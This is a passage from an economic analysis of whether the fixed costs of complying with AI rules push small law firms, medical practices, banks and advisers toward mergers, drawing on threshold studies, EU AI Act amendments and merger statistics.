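Small firms did worse than large ones when Frey and Presidente measured size by employees or assets, but not when they used sales. Their database contains mostly large and productive companies, and they advise caution about these comparisons. An earlier version of the study, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), reported an 8 percent fall in profits across all exposed firms and almost double that at small technology firms. Those earlier figures overstate the effect.

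Johnson (2023), one of the economists who studied the websites, concluded in the review *Economic research on privacy regulation* that most, but not all, research on the law had found harm to firms. Johnson also noted that some studies had found gains in privacy. A few tenths of a percent of production costs may be a reasonable price for those gains, but customers who care about privacy would still lose something if the law left them fewer vendors to choose from.

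### How the same thing could happen with AI tools

A professional firm that adopts AI tools is in a similar position to those websites. In the earlier cost formula, each tool costs a firm V dollars a year to review, whoever sells it. A firm that wants to cut its compliance costs will use fewer tools and keep the ones it depends on most. The company that already supplies a hospital's patient records software or a bank's account software also has an advantage, because the customer has checked it before and may only need to extend the contract.

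The market for AI tools could therefore become more concentrated even if no medical practice, law firm or bank closed. Customers' wish to have fewer suppliers to check would be enough to cause this, even if large vendors did not lobby for strict rules and were no better than small ones at complying with them.

It is harder to say whether the effect would fade, as it did on the web. Regulators did not fine any websites over their use of vendors until the end of 2020, and many sites may have added vendors again after seeing little enforcement. Bank examiners who ask about AI vendors at every visit would keep up the pressure. Putting a vendor's code back on a web page is also much easier than replacing an AI scribe that doctors have learned to use and staff have connected to patient records. But most of the websites were cutting existing vendors, while many small firms have yet to choose their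 first AI tool. New vendors could win those firms as customers by making their products easy to check.

Researchers could test the effect of the EU's duties for credit scoring by counting how many lenders use each vendor before and after December 2027. If lenders move to large vendors whose scores are no more accurate than those of smaller ones, this would suggest that they are choosing vendors for legal safety. If they move to vendors with clearly better scores, the law may only have sped up a change already under way.

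### A possible test in law

This evidence doesn't cover law firms. Britain's anti-money-laundering rules would be a good place to look for a comparable effect. They apply to solicitors who handle property sales, set up companies or manage trusts, but generally not to those who only conduct litigation. Since 2017, firms doing the regulated work have had to write an assessment of their money-laundering risks, in addition to checking clients' identities and keeping records. The assessment resembles an AI policy and its cost is nearly fixed, while the cost of identity checks grows with the number of clients.

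A difference-in-differences study could compare small property firms with small litigation firms before and after 2017. It would have to account for housing market changes, which affect only the property firms, and for the client checks that solicitors already had to do before 2017. It would also need to count firms that gave up property work but stayed open, just as small auditors could give up public companies and keep their other clients.

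## How small firms avoid, share or cut the cost

Small firms can avoid paying for a full AI compliance program without selling the business. Lawmakers can exempt them from a rule, or they can buy compliance services from a supplier, share the testing of tools with other firms, or use AI for part of the compliance work. Each option weakens the pressure to merge, but exemptions can distort how firms grow, and the suppliers may become more concentrated than the professions they serve.

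### Size exemptions and the firms near the line

A size exemption removes or reduces duties for firms below a stated size. It cuts fixed costs for the firms they burden most, and those firms usually don't have to do anything to benefit. However, it creates problems for firms near the threshold.

Suppose a rule requires every firm with ten or more professionals to run the AI program from the earlier cost formula, at $60,000 a year plus $500 per professional. If each new professional earns the owners $40,000 a year before compliance costs, a firm of nine that hires one more person loses $25,000 a year, because the program costs $65,000. Hiring two people gains the owners $14,500, and hiring five gains them $133,000. The owners are therefore better off staying at nine or adding at least two people at once, and the quickest way to add several is to buy another firm.

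Many American public companies stay just below such a line. In *Regulatory costs of being public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found an unusual number of companies just below each of three SEC thresholds based on public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. A company with a float under $75 million, for example, does not have to pay an outside auditor to check its internal controls. According to the economists' 2022 draft, the clustering did not exist before regulators introduced a threshold or after they abolished it.

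The companies stayed below the threshold mainly by replacing shares with debt, which let the economists estimate what the rules cost. A company with a float of $78 million can borrow $4 million, buy back shares and avoid the audit. A company at $100 million would have to borrow more than $25 million, and that much extra debt could cost it more than the audit would. At some float in between, the two costs are equal, so an estimate of what the extra debt costs a company of that size is also an estimate of what the rules cost it.

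By this method, each rule cost companies near its threshold between 1.2 and 1.8 percent of their market value. Together, the rules cost the median public company 4.3 percent. These costs affected private companies' decisions to list more than public companies' decisions to delist, probably because some are already sunk for a listed company. Even so, the 2022 draft attributed only 7.4 percent of the fall in new listings after 2000 to regulation. Much of the cost of a first AI policy is also sunk once a firm has written it, so AI duties may discourage professionals from opening a firm more than they push existing owners out.

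The Dodd-Frank Act subjected banks with more than $10 billion in assets to closer supervision and other new rules. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that banks approaching this threshold slowed their growth, mostly by taking in deposits more slowly, and earned a lower return on their assets. Banks that crossed it did so by buying other banks, and their targets were larger and riskier. Only three of the 93 banks that had reached $8 billion before 2015 were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. However, when the economists compared each bank with itself over time, the estimates were about as large but no longer statistically significant.

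Marsh and Jacobs (2026), in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, counted 61 banks that were below $10 billion in assets in 2010 and above it by the end of 2024. Of these, 57 remained under $50 billion, and their median growth was 9.9 percent a year, or 4.6 percent without mergers. Mergers made little difference among banks that stayed below $10 billion, where median growth was 4.9 percent a year with them and 4.3 percent without. These figures do not prove that the threshold caused the mergers, because a bank that buys others is more likely to cross any size threshold.

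The $10 billion threshold affects few banks, since 95 percent have $6 billion or less in assets. But prices have risen by about 40 percent since 2010, so a bank with $10 billion in 2024 was as large in real terms as one with about $7 billion in 2010. If lawmakers never adjust a threshold for inflation, it will gradually cover smaller firms.

The $30 billion threshold in the 2026 guidance on bank models should cause less distortion because the guidance is not binding. A binding AI rule with a size exemption could cause more distortion and exempt the wrong firms. The International Center for Law & Economics argued in a 2026 white paper that thresholds cause problems when regulators use size as a stand-in for risk without enough evidence. A two-person advisory firm whose AI agent can move clients' money may be more dangerous than a 500-person firm that uses AI to summarize meetings. Exempting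 low-risk uses at firms of any size would avoid that mistake and give firms no reason to limit hiring to stay exempt.

### Relief for smaller firms in the EU

The EU's AI Act already gave easier terms to small and medium-sized companies, which have fewer than 250 employees. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended several of these terms to "small mid-caps" so that a growing company does not face the rules for large ones as soon as it leaves the smaller category. Small mid-caps have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

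Companies in this group can use simplified technical documents, scale their quality controls to their size and get priority in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. They also face lower maximum fines. Few independents will benefit from the change, because most already had far fewer than 250 employees and most of the relief is for companies that develop AI systems rather than buy them. A small lender that builds its own credit-scoring model is an exception.

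Another amendment eased a duty on every firm that uses AI. The Act used to require firms to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. EU lawmakers explained that the stricter duty had especially burdened smaller companies. A solo lawyer could probably comply by taking a short course and keeping a record of it.

Critics from different camps consider the relief too small. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). ACT, a lobby group for small developers, points out in *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know as the AI Omnibus Enters* (2026) that postponing a duty does not make it cheaper. It cites Commission assessments that put the cost of compliance for one high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands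 of euros, far above the €9,000 to €14,500 that the Commission estimated in 2021 for a typical system, including verification. Whether the developer already has a quality management system may explain much of the gap.

If the higher figure is right, it affects professional firms by raising the price of their tools. A vendor with 3,000 customers can recover €300,000 by charging each €100, but a vendor with 30 customers would have to charge each €10,000. Exempting the buyers would not remove the large vendor's advantage.

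### When buying compliance beats merging

Small firms bought compliance services from outsiders long before AI. An investment adviser can hire an outside compliance officer for a few days a month. Adviser platforms supply many small advisers with software, record-keeping and often supervision. In medicine, practices can join a physician network without changing owners. The network's central office negotiates with insurers and helps with quality reporting, and it could also write one AI policy for all the practices.

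The closest equivalent in law is the umbrella firm. In *Faster, leaner, smarter*, Hibbert describes how it works in England. Self-employed solicitors practice under a regulated firm, which handles insurance, billing, file audits and compliance, including the AI policy. The solicitors keep most of the fees they earn. Hibbert founded and runs one such firm, Nexa Law, and so has a commercial reason to recommend the model.

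The simplest option is to use the AI that a supplier has built into software the firm already has. Hibbert notes that small firms can use the AI tools in LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products without a special purchase or IT project. Most US hospitals with predictive AI get models from the company that supplies their patient-record software. This saves the work of choosing and installing a tool, but someone in the firm still has to check what it produces.

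The earlier formula shows how much a firm should be willing to pay a supplier. Suppose a firm of N professionals would otherwise join another firm, so that together they have M professionals. Let K be the fixed cost of the AI program, here $60,000, and let g be the yearly cost of merging to each professional, which includes legal fees spread over several years and the loss of independence. The firm still has to do some work itself if it uses a supplier, such as reading the supplier's reports, and this costs R a year. A yearly fee P is better than merging if

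(P + R)/N < K/M + g,

which means that P must be below N(K/M + g) − R. The cost per user, c, is the same on both sides and drops out. The table assumes that g is $5,000 and R is $3,000.

| Professionals in the firm | Highest fee that beats running the program alone | Highest fee that beats merging with a firm of equal size | Highest fee that beats joining a firm of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $57,000 | $32,000 | $2,100 |
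| 3 | $57,000 | $42,000 | $12,200 |
| 10 | $57,000 | $77,000 | $47,600 |

The lowest figure in each row is the most a supplier can charge. For all three firms, that figure is the cost of joining the firm of 1,000. Compliance costs almost nothing per head there, so the fee a small firm should accept depends almost entirely on how much its owners value independence. If a solo professional would give up $20,000 a year to stay independent, the limit rises from $2,100 to about $17,100. A generous offer from the larger firm lowers the limit.

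A supplier that spends the same $60,000 on three tools and a policy needs only $1,200 from each customer if it has 50 customers, so it could serve a solo professional at a profit. With ten customers, it would need $6,000 from each, which is too much for the solo but easily affordable for the firm of ten. Hiring the supplier would not save the solo money if regulators and clients accept the light program from the earlier example. That program costs a solo $3,000 a year plus training, no more than the work the solo would still have to do after hiring the supplier.

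An umbrella firm charges much more than a compliance consultant because it does much more. If it keeps 25 percent of $500,000 in fees, the solicitor pays $125,000 a year, so AI compliance alone would rarely justify joining. A solo solicitor who closes a practice to join an umbrella is also no longer independent in the usual sense, even with the same hours and clients. The move would reduce the number of firms and count as consolidation in the statistics.

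Outsourced compliance often fails where a firm's work differs from the supplier's template. SEC examiners reported in 2015 that some outsourced compliance officers used generic checklists that did not fit the adviser's business. A consultant who approves an AI note-taker for 50 advisers may not know that one of them records meetings about a client's divorce. The firm also remains answerable to its regulator and clients, whatever the consultant promised. AuntMinnie's *MGMA urges HHS to establish guardrails for AI adoption* reports that the Medical Group Management Association, which represents practices that would benefit, has asked the government not to shift liability onto medical groups for technology that others developed.

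### Concentration among the suppliers

If small firms survive by buying compliance, the professions stay fragmented while their suppliers grow, which a count of independent firms would not show. If a profession consists of 1,000 equal firms, each has 0.1 percent of the market and the HHI is 10. If they all buy AI tools and compliance from three equal suppliers, the HHI among the suppliers is about 3,333, far above the level at which US antitrust agencies become concerned.

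European law may add to the suppliers' advantage. According to Orrick, high-risk systems such as credit scoring that are on the market before December 2, 2027 come under the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later. Established vendors can therefore delay compliance, while a vendor that enters the market in 2028 must comply from the start. Customers of established vendors also have a reason not to switch. The size of this advantage depends on how often vendors must change their models and how regulators interpret "substantially".

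Companies that sell legal or medical assistants often build them on a general model from a developer such as OpenAI. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, studied a theoretical market with one such developer and two companies that adapt its model and sell the result. Policies that made the two companies compete harder on quality always benefited customers, but they also raised the developer's profits and lowered the companies'. Policies that strengthened price competition could instead lower the developer's profits and raise the companies'. Falling computing costs raised the developer's profits and sometimes lowered the companies'.

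If real markets work this way, a rule that makes AI vendors publish their error rates would help a small law firm choose a tool but put financial pressure on those vendors. The model fixes the number of vendors at two, so it cannot show whether smaller ones would close.

A small client can usually get whatever a large vendor already gives everyone. This may include a security certificate, a summary of test results, a promise not to train models on client data, notice before a major update and a way to export its records. Terms that cost the vendor money for each client, such as a right to audit the vendor or a higher limit on its liability, are harder to get. Suppose it would cost a vendor $5,000 to answer a detailed question about how its tool was tested. The vendor will not answer it for a practice that pays $2,000 a year, but if 500 practices ask it through their professional association,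 the answer costs the vendor $10 per practice.

The law can also give small firms information they could never negotiate for themselves. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to include instructions that state how accurate it is and where it is likely to fail. A lender with ten employees will have the same right to those instructions as a large bank.

Large buyers have an informal advantage that is harder to regulate. In *Big Law's AI spending blitz threatens to crowd out smaller firms* (Balakrishnan, 2025), Andrea Johnson, a partner at the Canadian branch of the global law firm Dentons, said that being among the world's largest buyers of legal technology gives the firm insight into the many products its offices have adopted. Marshall Pawar, a founding partner of a small Vancouver firm, said that vendors offer to partner with big firms but rarely call his.

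### Testing once for many users

In principle, testing is the easiest part of compliance to share. If 100 practices of five doctors split the $163,000 cost of fully evaluating the note-drafting agent described earlier, each practice pays $1,630, or $326 per doctor. A group of 500 doctors that runs its own test pays the same amount per doctor. One laboratory can also test updated versions for all the practices.

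The laboratories that CHAI certifies started out working for developers, which can pay for a full test. But a laboratory that often fails its customers' products may lose their business. If medical practices paid instead, each would be tempted to wait for others to pay for the result.

Regional hubs are also at an early stage. Nong, Schulte and colleagues (2026) describe the Minnesota AI and Informatics Resource Hub, based at the University of Minnesota, in *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference*. In September 2025 its researchers met ten leaders from six of the state's health systems. The leaders used AI mostly for documentation and operations, and said that vendors often gave them too little information to judge a particular tool. They wanted practical governance guidelines, staff education, performance dashboards and tools that make vendors more open. The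 hub plans to do research and publish best practices and educational materials on a website, but the researchers do not mention testing tools on members' behalf. A two-doctor practice is unlikely to get better answers from vendors alone if health systems with technology departments struggle to get them.

Small hospitals can also rely on an academic partner, such as a university hospital that shares its record system and AI committee. But the partner's patients may be quite different, and the smaller hospital becomes more dependent on an institution that might one day want to buy it.

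Local differences limit what a shared test can establish. Even if a laboratory finds that a tool catches 80 percent of patients who have a condition and wrongly flags 10 percent of those who do not, the usefulness of the tool's alerts still depends on how common the condition is among local patients.

| Hospital | Sick patients per 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
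|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| B | 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |

Hospital B could work out the 14 percent from the laboratory's results and its own records, without repeating the test. This works only if the tool catches 80 percent of cases and wrongly flags 10 percent at both hospitals. Because a model's accuracy often varies between hospitals, Hospital B would still need a small local check.

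Shared tests should work better in law. A laboratory could measure how often a research tool invents or misdescribes Texas family-law decisions, and every family lawyer in Texas could use the result, because they all rely on the same cases. This would save the solo lawyer in the earlier example part of the 30 hours a year she spent on her policy and tool reviews, but she would still have to spend the 67 hours on citations, because a tool that is right 99 percent of the time can still be wrong in the brief she is about to sign.

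The EU's sandboxes could give small vendors a form of shared testing, where the lessons of one test help others. ACT calls promised access to a new EU-level sandbox "not yet a guarantee" because the entry requirements remain unclear.

### Does AI level the field?

Some lawyers and vendors expect AI to let a small firm do the work of a large one. Hibbert argues that a small practice can choose a tool and start saving time while a large firm is still reviewing the risks. He cites estimates that AI saves a British lawyer about 140 hours a year, rising to 240 within three years. He reckons that 140 hours would let a lawyer take on 10 to 15 percent more client work.

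Most of the numbers in this debate come from companies that sell software to lawyers. Smokeball, whose customers are mostly small firms, reported that the share of small US firms and solo lawyers using generative AI rose from 27 percent in 2023 to 53 percent by early 2025. Other surveys from around that time put adoption at about 20 percent, so Smokeball may have reached firms that were unusually keen on AI or asked a broader question. Hibbert also cites an Australian finding that growing firms were nearly three times as likely to use automation as shrinking ones, but firms with growing revenue can afford more software.

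Jennifer Allen, a partner at a small corporate firm in Toronto, was less hopeful. She told Balakrishnan that much of the technology was too expensive for anyone but big firms. As a customer, she would gain from lower prices. Mark Doble, whose company Alexi sells AI to law firms, worries that large firms are adopting tools in ways that small ones will struggle to match, though he presumably wants small firms to buy more of them. Clio, which sells practice software to many small firms, reported in 2025 that solo and small firms had historically adopted new technology earlier than large ones but were behind on AI, possibly because they lacked resources.

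The American Bar Association's AI task force, which has no product to sell, also expects law firms to divide into technology "haves" and "have-nots". Nicole Black's *Lessons From The ABA’s Second Report On The Next Phase Of Legal* (Above the Law, 2025) summarizes the task force's report and adds that many of the most advanced tools remain too expensive for small firms. Black works for 8am, another company that sells software to lawyers. She notes that most lawyers still use AI for routine work such as correspondence and general research, which a cheap tool can handle. The gap should therefore matter more once firms start using AI for complex cases.

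Compliance makes high software prices harder to avoid, though the prices themselves are not a compliance cost. Lawyers told Balakrishnan that they must use specialized software to protect confidential information, which rules out the cheapest consumer products, and that firms billing by the hour cannot add the cost to their bills. Some hope to recover it by charging fixed fees, which would let the firm keep the value of the time the software saves.

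Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, found that mid-sized firms were more likely than small or large ones to see a high return on it. If that is right, AI may favor firms with enough lawyers to share the fixed costs and few enough to make decisions quickly. Some smaller firms are not worried. Debbie Weinstein, a partner at an Ottawa firm of about 25 lawyers, told Balakrishnan that her clients do not want to work with national firms.

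If AI saves every lawyer 140 hours, large firms save those hours too, so a small firm has to gain more per lawyer than a large one to cover its higher compliance cost. A small firm that lacks junior staff might well gain more from a tool that does junior work. Under the full $60,000 program, the fixed cost per lawyer is $5,940 higher in a firm of ten than in a firm of 1,000. At $300 an hour, AI would have to save each lawyer in the smaller firm about 20 more hours a year than it saves a lawyer in the larger one, which seems possible. A solo lawyer would need about 200 extra hours, which does not seem possible. If the solo lawyer can use the light program and the large firm reviews thirty tools, as in the earlier example, the gap shrinks to $1,700, or about six hours.

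AI can also do some of the compliance work. It can draft a policy, compare a vendor's contract with a checklist, sort logs for review or fill in a client's security questionnaire. If AI halves the program's fixed cost but adds a fourth tool to review, the full program costs $35,000 instead of $60,000. Every firm saves $25,000, all of which goes to the one lawyer in a solo practice but which comes to $25 per lawyer in a firm of 1,000. This saving is a better reason to expect AI to help small firms than the hours it saves on client work. Surveys of AI use have not yet shown how much compliance time firms of different sizes save, and someone still has to check the policy and sign the questionnaire.

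Larger firms again have the advantage on tasks that are repeated many times. The OECD cites estimates, from a company that sells AI agents, that an agent handles a customer inquiry for $0.25 to $0.50, compared with $3 to $6 for a person. If a practice saves $4 per inquiry, it needs 15,000 inquiries a year to cover a $60,000 compliance program. Two doctors who each see 20 patients a day on 220 days a year have 8,800 visits, so even with one inquiry per visit they would save only $35,200. They could still save money overall if their scheduling software included an agent that was already tested and left them little to check.

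## Why firms are merging now

Small firms have cheaper ways to meet AI duties than selling, but many owners sold or merged in 2025 and 2026. Some may have wanted to share the cost of complying with AI rules, and others the cost of buying AI (licenses, engineers and training). Others may have had reasons unrelated to AI, such as low fees or retirement. The two AI costs are easy to confuse because both are largely fixed and a merger announcement that promises investment in AI could refer to either, but lighter rules would reduce only the cost of compliance.

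The American Bar Association's ethics opinion on AI and FINRA's AI notice to brokers both came out in mid-2024, and the Joint Commission's AI guidance for hospitals followed in 2025. A merger trend that began earlier must have started for other reasons, although AI compliance could still have sped it up.

### Doctors: an old trend with a clear motive

The AMA has surveyed doctors about their practices since 2012 and defines a private practice as one wholly owned by physicians. The first and latest figures in the table come from its *More physicians move to practices owned by hospitals & private equity groups*. The rest come from two earlier releases, *Shifts away from smaller and private practices pick up speed* and *3 top reasons why doctors are selling their practices to hospitals*.

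| Survey | Physicians in private practice | Average change per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 60.1% | |
| 2018 | 54% | −1.0 points |
| 2020 | 49.1% | −2.5 points |
| 2022 | 46.7% | −1.2 points |
| 2024 | 42.2% | −2.3 points |

The steepest fall came between 2018 and 2020, before any doctor had a generative AI scribe. The decline between 2022 and 2024 was nearly as steep, and the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) shows that the share of physicians using AI at work doubled between 2023 and early 2026. But the apparent speed-up after 2022 could easily be chance. The AMA surveyed about 3,500 doctors in earlier years and 5,000 in 2024, so the 2.1-point difference between the last two declines has a standard error of about 2 points. The AMA also changed its questions about ownership in 2024.

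Physicians began moving away from small practices long before the survey. Medical Economics' *Physician private practice ‘unraveling’ due to low payment, high costs, administrative burdens* (2025) reports that about 80 percent of physicians worked in practices of ten or fewer doctors in the early 1980s, compared with 61.4 percent in 2012 and 47.4 percent in 2024. The AMA's *Employed physicians outnumber self-employed* notes that the share of self-employed physicians fell by 14 points between 1988 and 1994, twice the fall in the six years to 2018.

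The 2024 survey also asked why independent physicians had sold practices to a hospital, private equity firm or insurer in the previous ten years. The AMA's *Reasons that private practices were sold* lists the six possible reasons it offered. The most common was to negotiate higher payment rates, which 70.8 percent rated important or very important. Access to costly resources followed with 64.9 percent, and help with payers' regulatory and administrative requirements with 63.6 percent. Between 48 and 55 percent gave the same rating to each of the other three, which were joining payment schemes that carry financial risk, offering patients more services and competing for staff.

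None of the six reasons is explicitly about AI. "Costly resources" could include AI software, along with scanners and record systems, and payers' requirements are an older kind of compliance cost, such as getting an insurer's approval before treatment. The answers therefore support the idea that paperwork in general helps persuade owners to sell, but not that AI paperwork does. The top three reasons were the same for practices sold in 2014–2019 and in 2020–2024. The AMA lobbies for higher Medicare payments, so it has an interest in this ranking, but sellers, who also complain about paperwork, have little reason to play it down.

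### What a hospital gains by buying a practice

Prices after a sale are better evidence of motive than what sellers say. In *Are Hospital Acquisitions of Physician Practices Anticompetitive?*, Cooper, Craig and colleagues (2025) combined data on hospital purchases with claims from a large national insurer. They studied childbirth because it is the most common hospital admission among privately insured patients. After the purchases, hospital prices rose by an average of 3.3 percent and physician prices by 15.1 percent, with no detectable change in quality.

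Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals' physician practice acquisitions reduce competition, raise prices, analysis finds* describes economists' analysis of 276 purchases and 66 "integration events", years in which the share of physicians working for a hospital jumped. Two years later, a birth cost $475 more at the hospital and $502 more for the physician. When a hospital acquired more doctors in a specialty, prices for its existing doctors in that specialty rose 9 percent.

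Cooper and colleagues found evidence for three ways a hospital's purchase of a doctors' practice raises prices. Rival hospitals may lose access to the doctors who used to send them patients. If an insurer refuses to pay the practice more, its patients may go to other practices the same hospital owns, so the hospital loses little by holding out. The purchase may also leave fewer competing doctors in the area.

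The amounts are large compared with AI compliance costs. If four obstetricians deliver 400 babies a year for privately insured patients, an extra $502 per birth is worth $200,800 a year to whoever owns the practice. Joining a hospital that already runs the full AI program from the earlier formula would save the practice about $60,000 in fixed costs, less than a third as much. If it needs only the light program, it would save around $3,000.

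According to Healthcare Dive, the American Hospital Association objected that the study relies on old data from UnitedHealthcare, whose parent company is itself a major buyer of practices. The insurer's interests do not change the prices it paid, but the age of the data is a fair complaint, since the purchases date from 2008 to 2016. GAO's *Health Care Consolidation* (2025), a review of studies published since 2021, similarly found that hospitals' links with physicians can raise prices and spending, generally without changing quality.

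Healthcare Dive reports that 99.9 percent of the transactions in the study were too small for the buyer to have to notify the antitrust agencies. A hospital can therefore gain bargaining power one practice at a time, like the hospital group in the earlier example that bought ten small practices.

### The 2026 count of doctors

The Physicians Advocacy Institute's *PAI-Avalere Health Report on Physician Employment Trends and Practice Acquisitions* has the most recent national figures on physician employment. By January 2026, 82.0 percent of physicians worked for hospitals or other corporate owners, up from 77.6 percent two years earlier. Hospitals alone employed 59.7 percent. A separate analysis by the data company Trilliant Health put that share at 59.4 percent, according to *59% of US physicians are now hospital-employed* (Newitt, 2026).

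These levels are much higher than the AMA's. Becker's ASC's *Only 1 in 5 physicians is independent* notes that the institute's method may classify some physician-owned corporations as corporate-owned. The institute also campaigns against corporate ownership of medicine. But it has used the same database throughout, so its trend is probably more reliable than its levels.

At first sight, the rise in physician employment supports the idea that AI has pushed doctors out of independence. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nearly 80% of physicians now employed by hospitals, corporations* reports that 19,100 physicians became employees in 2022 and 2023, and 48,100 in the next two years. Medical Economics' *Physician independence vanishes as corporate medicine swallows up U.S. health care* (2026) adds that hospitals took on 29,600 of the 48,100 in 2025 alone, the year the Joint Commission published its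 AI guidance.

But the number of employed physicians can grow without independents leaving, for example when young doctors take hospital jobs. The number of independent physicians fell by 23,900 in 2024 and 2025, half the growth in employees. The institute's figures imply that there were about 273,100 independents in 2018, 144,800 at the start of 2024 and 120,900 at the start of 2026, a decline of about 10 percent a year in the first six years and 8.6 percent a year in the last two. The number of physician-owned practices also fell more slowly, by about 6.4 percent a year compared with 8.3 percent before. If AI compliance had been driving out independents, these declines should have sped up as AI spread.

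The comparison does not rule out a small effect, because independents might have left even more slowly without AI. It is also too early to see the effect of changes that began in 2026, such as the Joint Commission's certification program. Regional differences give little evidence of an effect. Hospital employment grew fastest in the South, where Texas and Louisiana have disclosure rules for medical AI, but those rules cost little, and the institute found similar overall growth in every region.

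Private equity ownership of medical practices is mostly recent, unlike hospital ownership. Private equity-owned practices employed 6.5 percent of physicians in 2024, up from about 4.5 percent in 2020 and 2022. These investors would benefit from spreading the cost of AI compliance over many practices, but they were buying practices before those duties existed.

### Law firms: more mergers, from a low base

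SurePoint, which sells software and data to law firms, counted 59 law firm mergers in 2025, up 25 percent from 2024 and the most since it began counting (*2025 State of the Legal Industry*). These mergers moved 2,349 lawyers into larger firms. Ashurst and Perkins Coie combined in June 2026, and Hogan Lovells and Cadwalader completed the largest law firm merger ever in July, creating a firm with more than $3.6 billion in revenue, according to Cox (2026), *Hogan Lovells Cadwalader completes largest ever law firm merger*. Chambers (2026) had counted at least 16 announced deals due to close that year.

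Other counts make 2025 look less exceptional. The consulting firm Fairfax Associates counted 47 mergers in the first three quarters, up from 43 a year earlier. At that pace the year would end with about 63, below the record of 71 reported in Above the Law's *Climbing Back To The High Of Law Firm Merger Mania*. Fairfax's lowest count was 40, in 2020. LawFuel cites another count, with 115 American combinations in 2019, when no AI rule for lawyers existed. The counts use different definitions and cannot be combined into one series, but much of the recent rise looks like a recovery from the pandemic.

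The sizes of the merging firms fit the fixed-cost argument better. The median deal in SurePoint's data moved only 11 lawyers, and two-thirds of the mergers began with firms outside the 200 largest. Mid-sized firms took part in 36 mergers in 2025, up from 17 in 2021, while the number involving the 200 largest firms barely changed. By the earlier formula, joining a firm of 100 lawyers would save a ten-lawyer firm $5,400 per lawyer a year in fixed AI compliance costs. SurePoint's chief executive names spreading fixed costs as one reason to merge, along with more varied practices and the scale to compete for larger matters, but does not single out AI.

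If compliance costs are driving mergers, mergers should also be most common where compliance duties are heaviest. In law that means litigation, since courts punish invented citations and no one inspects a contract lawyer's drafts in the same way. Litigation was the largest practice acquired in 88 percent of the 2025 mergers. However, that share has risen steadily since 2020, years before the first sanctions for AI errors. Litigation was also one of the practices where client demand was growing, so a buyer looking for growth would have chosen the same firms.

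SurePoint counted 28,659 lawyers who changed employers through lateral hiring in 2025, about twelve times as many as moved through mergers. The share of the 200 largest firms' lateral hires who came from smaller firms fell to 26 percent that year, though it should have risen if compliance costs were driving lawyers out of small firms. The top 50 firms made almost 40 percent of the group's lateral hires, up from 35 percent in 2023, but they recruited mainly from other large firms.

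### What Perkins Coie and Ashurst said

In November 2025, Perkins Coie of Seattle and Ashurst of London announced the merger that created a firm of about 3,000 lawyers. Few recent deals have been linked so openly to AI. In a press release quoted in ABA Journal's *2 BigLaw firms announce merger that will 'leverage the power of AI'*, the firms said that strong finances had let them invest in "industry-leading technology and AI systems". Balakrishnan reported that they wanted a larger firm to invest more in AI and hire technology specialists. When the partners approved the deal, Perkins Coie's managing partner again listed "technological leadership" among its benefits, after scale and industry knowledge.

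All of this concerns buying and building AI. Compliance would be a poor reason for firms of this size to merge. If two firms each had 1,500 lawyers and spent $1.3 million a year on AI governance and thirty tool reviews, merging would save $433 per lawyer a year, about 0.05 percent of the merged firm's expected revenue per lawyer.

Both firms also had reasons unrelated to AI. Ashurst's chief executive said the firm had wanted to grow in the United States for many years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Perkins Coie to Merge With Ashurst in Latest Big Law Tie-Up* (2025). *Law Firm Merger Boom in 2026?* (Brown, 2025) describes a difficult year for Perkins Coie. President Trump had tried to cut off the firm's access to the federal government because of its work for Democratic causes. It won a permanent injunction, but clients still worried about how well it could deal with regulators. It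 had also laid off 5 percent of its American professional staff. Merger announcements are partly advertising, so firms have reason to emphasize AI rather than their clients' worries.

### Weak demand and rising costs

Citigroup, which lends to many law firms, surveyed more than 200 of them and found that demand for their work grew by only 1.9 percent in the first nine months of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds*, 2025). A firm that wants to grow faster than that has to take work from others, and Gretta Rusanow of Citi said the way to outperform was "to buy that growth" by merging or hiring.

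Brown reports that expenses also rose, by 9.1 percent, and that Citi's forecast linked the need for scale to higher spending, "particularly in the wake of Gen AI adoption". This is the clearest statement in the legal industry that AI encourages mergers. But the costs Citi listed were salaried lawyers, a more senior mix of staff, technology, specialists in areas such as billing, and office space. The survey did not report compliance separately.

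These firms were not in distress either. They raised their rates by 9.6 percent, and their revenue grew by 11.3 percent, faster than their expenses. A firm that started the year spending 60 percent of its revenue would have increased its profit by about 15 percent. Citi's respondents included 80 of the 100 largest American firms, so these figures are weak evidence about a ten-lawyer firm, which may not be able to raise its rates as easily.

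Outside investors could become a stronger force. American law firms can get around the ban on outside ownership by moving their administrative work into a management services organization, a separate company that private equity can invest in. SurePoint reports that two US firms, one with 70 lawyers and one with about 1,750, said in 2025 that they were exploring this. Such a company could handle AI vetting for several firms, which would lower the cost per lawyer without a merger.

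### Banks and investment advisers

Bank mergers have followed interest rates more visibly than AI. S&P Global counted roughly 200 US bank mergers announced in 2021, about 100 in 2023 and about 125 in 2024, and the pace rose again in 2025. When interest rates jumped in 2022, the market value of banks' older loans and bonds fell. A buyer has to record these at market value, so many purchases would have started with a large loss. Deals recovered as that problem eased. Regulators also made mergers simpler in 2025, when the OCC restored its faster review of some applications and the FDIC withdrew a stricter policy from 2024.

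Regulation affects bank mergers in two ways. The cost of compliance may persuade a small bank to sell, as it did to some unknown extent after Dodd-Frank, and the approval process determines how quickly buyers can complete a deal. The recent rise in mergers fits the second explanation better, since community bankers have been considering more offers while worrying less about regulation. Many small banks also have aging managers and no obvious successor.

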